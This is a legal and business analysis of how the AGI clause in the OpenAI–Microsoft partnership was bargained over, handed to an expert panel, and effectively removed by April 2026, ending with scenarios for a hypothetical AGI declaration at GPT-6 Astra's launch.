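Musk withdrew the lawsuit on 11 June 2024, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's motion to dismiss, and gave no public reason. The court therefore never ruled on GPT-4. His new complaint that August still cited OpenAI's definition of AGI in a footnote (HackerNoon, *OpenAI sued by Elon Musk for violating non-profit charter*, 2024). Microsoft was a defendant by the time of the *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), which removed one of the obstacles to such a ruling.

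But the claims that reached trial were about Musk's donations, and the jury did not have to decide whether any model was AGI. The Information reported that Judge Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI.

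## How the AGI clause was bargained over, changed and removed

OpenAI's board never declared AGI, but the possibility that it might gave OpenAI leverage in negotiations. Microsoft had built many products on OpenAI's models, so it had good reason to make concessions in exchange for secure access to later ones. It obtained most of that security in October 2025. Six months later, the companies announced terms under which AGI no longer seemed to matter. By September 2026, OpenAI's president could say he thought AGI had arrived without the statement putting any of Microsoft's rights at risk.

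### The value of an unused power

Suppose that access to OpenAI's future models was worth $100 billion to Microsoft, and its executives saw a 10 per cent chance of the board declaring AGI and cutting them off. On average the clause would cost Microsoft $10 billion, so the company should have been willing to give up roughly that much to remove it. This would be true even if the board never declared AGI, as long as Microsoft believed it might, which became easier to believe as the models improved.

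The AGI clause was originally meant to stop a company like Microsoft from misusing AGI. In October 2024, The New York Times, citing someone with knowledge of the negotiations, reported that OpenAI's executives now regarded the clause as a way to get better terms from Microsoft. If the board had then declared AGI, that report would have helped Microsoft argue that the board had acted in bad faith.

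In 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft were negotiating over the recapitalization. OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement soon because of SoftBank's deadline. Windows Central reported that Microsoft was worried OpenAI might declare AGI prematurely, and that Microsoft could sue for bad faith but might get stuck in court.

Microsoft's worry also suggests that, under the 2023 contract, the board could still declare AGI using the original test, and that the profit test was a separate route. If AGI counted only once Microsoft had approved a finding that OpenAI could make about $100 billion in profit, Microsoft could have withheld approval and would have had little to fear.

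OpenAI's threat to declare AGI had limits, though. It ran its models on Microsoft's computers, and if it had declared AGI during the talks, it could have lost Microsoft's consent and much of SoftBank's money. If a court had then rejected the declaration, Microsoft would have taken the next one less seriously. Both companies had a reason to settle because each could do the other a lot of damage.

### The "Five Levels" paper and the coding agent

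By July 2024 OpenAI had a five-level scale of progress towards AGI, including a level for AI that could do the work of an organisation. Fortune (2024) found it unclear whether the important milestone was level 4, at which AI helps with inventions, and where superintelligence belonged on the scale.

In June 2025, WIRED reported on an unpublished OpenAI paper that also divided general AI into five levels. According to TMCnet's *OpenAI–Microsoft Rift Centers on AGI Trigger Clause*, the paper was causing friction with Microsoft, and its scale challenged the idea that a system either is AGI or isn't.

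The contract required a yes-or-no answer on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. If OpenAI had published a paper placing its best model on level 2 and declared AGI a few months later, Microsoft would have used the paper against it in court. But a published scale could have helped OpenAI by showing that the company had settled on a test before it had a system that might pass.

OpenAI denied that it left the paper unpublished because of Microsoft. That is plausible, since companies leave many internal papers unpublished for other reasons, such as disagreement among the researchers. Still, the clause gave OpenAI a financial reason to be careful about what it published on the definition of AGI, whether or not that reason mattered here.

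OpenAI also reportedly considered invoking the clause over a coding agent, a program that writes and tests software with little supervision. This would have been hard to justify under the contract's definition, because software developers make up only about 1 per cent of American workers. A system could outperform all of them and still be worse than humans at most economically valuable work.

OpenAI's best reply, though a weak one, would have been that a good enough coding agent can write software for other jobs, such as bookkeeping or scheduling deliveries. The definition covers what a system does better than humans, which is hard to extend to everything the system might one day build. A coding agent would have had a better chance under the profit test, because businesses spend so much on software, but OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval under that test.

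If the report is right, OpenAI had begun to treat the clause as something it might use. The report does not show that the board was close to a vote, because "considered" could mean anything from a conversation between two executives to a draft resolution.

### The contract of October 2025

The companies announced a new contract on 28 October 2025, the day OpenAI completed its recapitalization. Under the new contract, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement did not specify that the board had to make the declaration.

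Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models that OpenAI developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The companies did not explain what these guardrails were.

With this change, the clause no longer kept AGI out of Microsoft's licence, but a finding of AGI would still have affected three things:

- **Exclusivity.** Until AGI, Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property. Azure was also the only cloud service that could offer OpenAI's API, the channel through which other companies' software uses the models.
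- **Revenue.** OpenAI paid Microsoft a share of its revenue, and would do so until the panel verified AGI.
- **Research methods.** Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's confidential methods for developing models until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

The research category included models that OpenAI meant only for research or internal use. It excluded model architecture, model weights, and the code for running and fine-tuning models, so Microsoft would keep its rights to those. If, after verification, OpenAI used a powerful internal model to train a cheaper one for sale, Microsoft could use the cheaper model through 2032 but would have no right to the internal model or the methods OpenAI had used to make it.

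Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, it had to keep its models below certain limits on computing power. The announcement tied these limits to the declaration rather than the panel's verification, so a declaration might have freed Microsoft to train larger models even if the panel later disagreed. This would have given OpenAI a reason not to declare AGI too casually.

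Nolan (2025) concluded that Microsoft had kept most of what it valued in the partnership and gained a large equity stake. That seems right, but OpenAI also got the restructuring it had promised its investors, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power.

### What the expert panel could have decided

The companies published almost nothing about the panel. They did not name its members or disclose how many there would be, who would choose them, how long they would have to decide, or whether the decision had to be unanimous. No public document shows that the companies had appointed anyone.

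They did not publish the panel's standard either, which could have been the 2019 definition, the profit test, or something new. The word "verified" could mean that the experts would have decided for themselves whether a system was AGI, or only that they would have checked whether OpenAI's conclusion was reasonable. In a close case, a panel deciding for itself might have rejected a declaration that would have passed a check for reasonableness.

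Finding independent experts would also have been hard. Many of the people who understand these systems best have worked for OpenAI, Microsoft or a competitor, or own shares in one of them. A professor whose lab depends on free computing from Microsoft might not look independent to OpenAI.

#### Expert determination

Companies often ask an outside expert to settle a technical question under a contract, which lawyers call expert determination. In a typical case, the buyer and seller of a business disagree about how much cash it held on the day of the sale, and an accountant decides. In arbitration, by contrast, a private judge hears the whole legal dispute.

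In *Penton Business Media v. Informa* (2018), Delaware's Court of Chancery explained that an expert normally decides a specific factual question within the expert's field. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Terrell v. Kiromic Biopharma* (2023). The OpenAI panel's role sounds like expert determination, but the companies could have given the panel an arbitrator's powers, and only the contract would show whether they did.

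Courts keep experts to the question the contract gives them. In *Chicago Bridge v. Westinghouse* (2017), Westinghouse had bought a nuclear construction business, then claimed that the seller owed it more than $2 billion and wanted an independent auditor to decide. Much of its claim was that the seller's accounting had been wrong for years. Delaware's Supreme Court held that the auditor's job was only to account for changes in the business between the deal's signing and completion.

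Within those limits, a court will usually enforce an expert's decision unless there was fraud or bad faith, or the expert did not follow the contract's instructions. Some contracts also allow a challenge for an obvious error, such as an arithmetic mistake. A judge will not normally reopen the question just because another expert would have answered it differently.

Questions about what the contract means, such as whether "most" work is measured by jobs or wages, are more open to review. If the contract left only the facts to the panel, a judge could decide them and might reject the panel's result. If the companies had also let the panel interpret the definition, they would probably have had to accept its reading.

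If the panel had been an arbitration tribunal, its decision would have been even harder to challenge on a point of law. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, courts can set aside an award for corruption, evident partiality or serious misconduct, or because the arbitrators exceeded their powers, but not for an ordinary legal mistake.

The panel therefore gave both companies some protection. OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's rights with a declaration that nobody else believed, and Microsoft could not block a genuine one by withholding its approval. In exchange, both accepted that a few outsiders might make a decision worth billions and that a court would probably not correct any mistake.

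### February 2026

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon, one of Microsoft's main competitors in cloud computing. According to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026), Amazon planned to invest $50 billion and would be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents.

OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement the same day to reassure people that their own contract had not changed. It included the sentence "AGI definition and processes are unchanged" (OpenAI, 2026; Microsoft). The statement confirmed that the contract defined AGI, but the companies did not repeat the definition or add anything about the panel.

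The Amazon deal made the clause more important in one respect. Under the joint statement, Azure remained the exclusive host of OpenAI's "stateless" APIs, which handle each request without keeping a record of earlier ones. Even requests that came through OpenAI's work with Amazon had to run on Azure. A finding of AGI would have ended that exclusivity, and Amazon now had $50 billion at stake in OpenAI and its own cloud capacity to sell.

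The assurance lasted two months. Microsoft made some noises about disputing the Amazon deal, Foley writes, but did not take legal action.

### April 2026

The companies announced another amendment on 27 April 2026. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider, although they would normally appear on Azure first. Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a revenue share through 2030 at the existing percentage, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

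Neither OpenAI (2026) nor Microsoft mentioned AGI in its announcement, and the two texts list the same terms. Observers inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the companies had removed the AGI clause.

Sources differed in how confidently they said the clause was gone. Foley states it without qualification, while Willison reached the same conclusion "as far as I can tell" and noted that The Verge agreed. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* is more cautious, calling the phrase an "apparent reference" to the clause. Quartz (2026) said that Microsoft no longer needed to assess whether OpenAI had reached AGI before working out its obligations. That is slightly inaccurate, because under the October terms the panel would have made the assessment, and OpenAI, not Microsoft, would have stopped paying.

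The inference is strong for most of the October terms. AGI could not end Microsoft's exclusivity, because the amendment had already ended it. AGI also could not affect the revenue share, which was now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The licence to models and products already covered AGI and kept its fixed end date.

The evidence that the clause was removed is weaker for the research methods. Under the October terms, Microsoft's rights to them would have ended when the panel verified AGI or after 2030. The April announcements covered only "models and products", so it is unclear whether Microsoft still had rights to the research and, if it did, whether AGI could still end them. The announcements also did not mention the limits on Microsoft's use of computing power. A small part of the clause could have survived in the contract undisclosed.

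#### A cap instead of a milestone

OpenAI pays Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue, according to a CNBC source cited by Quartz. These payments are now capped at $38 billion, a change that could save OpenAI an estimated $97 billion through 2030, according to The Information's figures in Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn*.

If OpenAI pays 20 per cent of its revenue, it would reach a $38 billion cap after earning $190 billion. Without the cap it would have paid about $135 billion, which implies revenue of about $675 billion. If both figures cover the same period, OpenAI expects to reach the cap after earning little more than a quarter of that revenue, and could stop paying well before the end of 2030.

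Before April, OpenAI could end the payments early only by persuading a panel that it had built AGI. Now the payments end early if OpenAI sells enough. Sales are much easier to measure than AGI, and the change removed most of OpenAI's financial reason to declare AGI.

Microsoft gave up exclusivity, but this was probably worth less to it than before. David Berry, an analyst quoted by Foley, said Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI and working with Anthropic, a competitor. A finding of AGI could also no longer stop OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. On an earnings call that week, Amy Hood told investors the intellectual property from Microsoft's partnerships was "free to us for a long time". She did not name OpenAI, but a licence with a fixed end date fits that description much better than one that a board vote could cut short.

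### "Welcome to the AGI era"

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which can work directly inside other software. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the model formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while booking a tennis court. According to Fortune (2026), Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thinks this ability to use a computer could mark the start of the "AGI era".

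Brockman told reporters that he left it to others to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI, but added, "I think we're there" (The Next Web (2026), citing the Washington Post). He closed the briefing by welcoming the reporters to the AGI era. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) reported that he had "declared" its arrival, though he had given a personal opinion and the board had not voted on anything.

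At a press briefing, a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report by The New Stack quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. This is the clearest public confirmation that the clause was gone. It isn't the text of a contract, but Brockman was in a position to know and had no obvious reason to give up a right that OpenAI still had.

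Brockman could hardly have spoken so freely a year earlier. Under the October terms, Microsoft might have argued that OpenAI had declared AGI and that this lifted the limits on Microsoft's computing power. The argument would have been weak, because Brockman had presented his view as personal, but OpenAI's lawyers would surely have preferred to avoid it. His description of AGI as a "gray, fuzzy thing" would also have been awkward if OpenAI were trying to convince a panel that it had met a precise definition.

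A panel asked whether Astra met the contract's definition would have had strong evidence of its skill at desk work. OpenAI had also judged the model capable of finding and exploiting unknown security flaws without step-by-step human guidance, which suggests considerable autonomy. But all the tasks OpenAI showed were done on a computer, so the panel's answer might have depended on whether it measured work by jobs or by wages.

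### If the board had declared AGI that day

The table shows what would probably have happened under each version of the contract if the board had formally declared on 3 September 2026 that Astra was AGI.

The dollar amounts assume that OpenAI earns $5 billion a month, and so owes Microsoft $1 billion a month, and that the panel takes six months to agree with the board. They also assume a cap of $38 billion, with OpenAI not yet having paid anything toward it.

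| Terms | What OpenAI would need next | Microsoft's access to Astra and later models | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Nothing, according to OpenAI's public description | Microsoft loses Astra but keeps earlier models. The companies probably fight over later models that are not themselves AGI | Microsoft keeps its capped financial stake and probably sues for access |
| 2023 | If the profit test is the only route, proof that Astra can make about $100 billion, and Microsoft's approval. If the board's original power survives, nothing | Microsoft keeps access until it approves the finding. If the board can act alone, the result is the same as in 2019 | The companies argue about profit forecasts, or about which test applies |
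| October 2025 | Verification by the expert panel | Microsoft keeps access through 2032, including to AGI | The limits on Microsoft's computing power end with the declaration. OpenAI pays $6 billion during the review, then stops. Microsoft loses exclusivity and its rights to research methods |
| April 2026 | Nothing, because the declaration has no announced effect on the contract | Microsoft keeps its non-exclusive licence through 2032 | OpenAI keeps paying $1 billion a month and reaches the cap after 38 months, in late 2029 |
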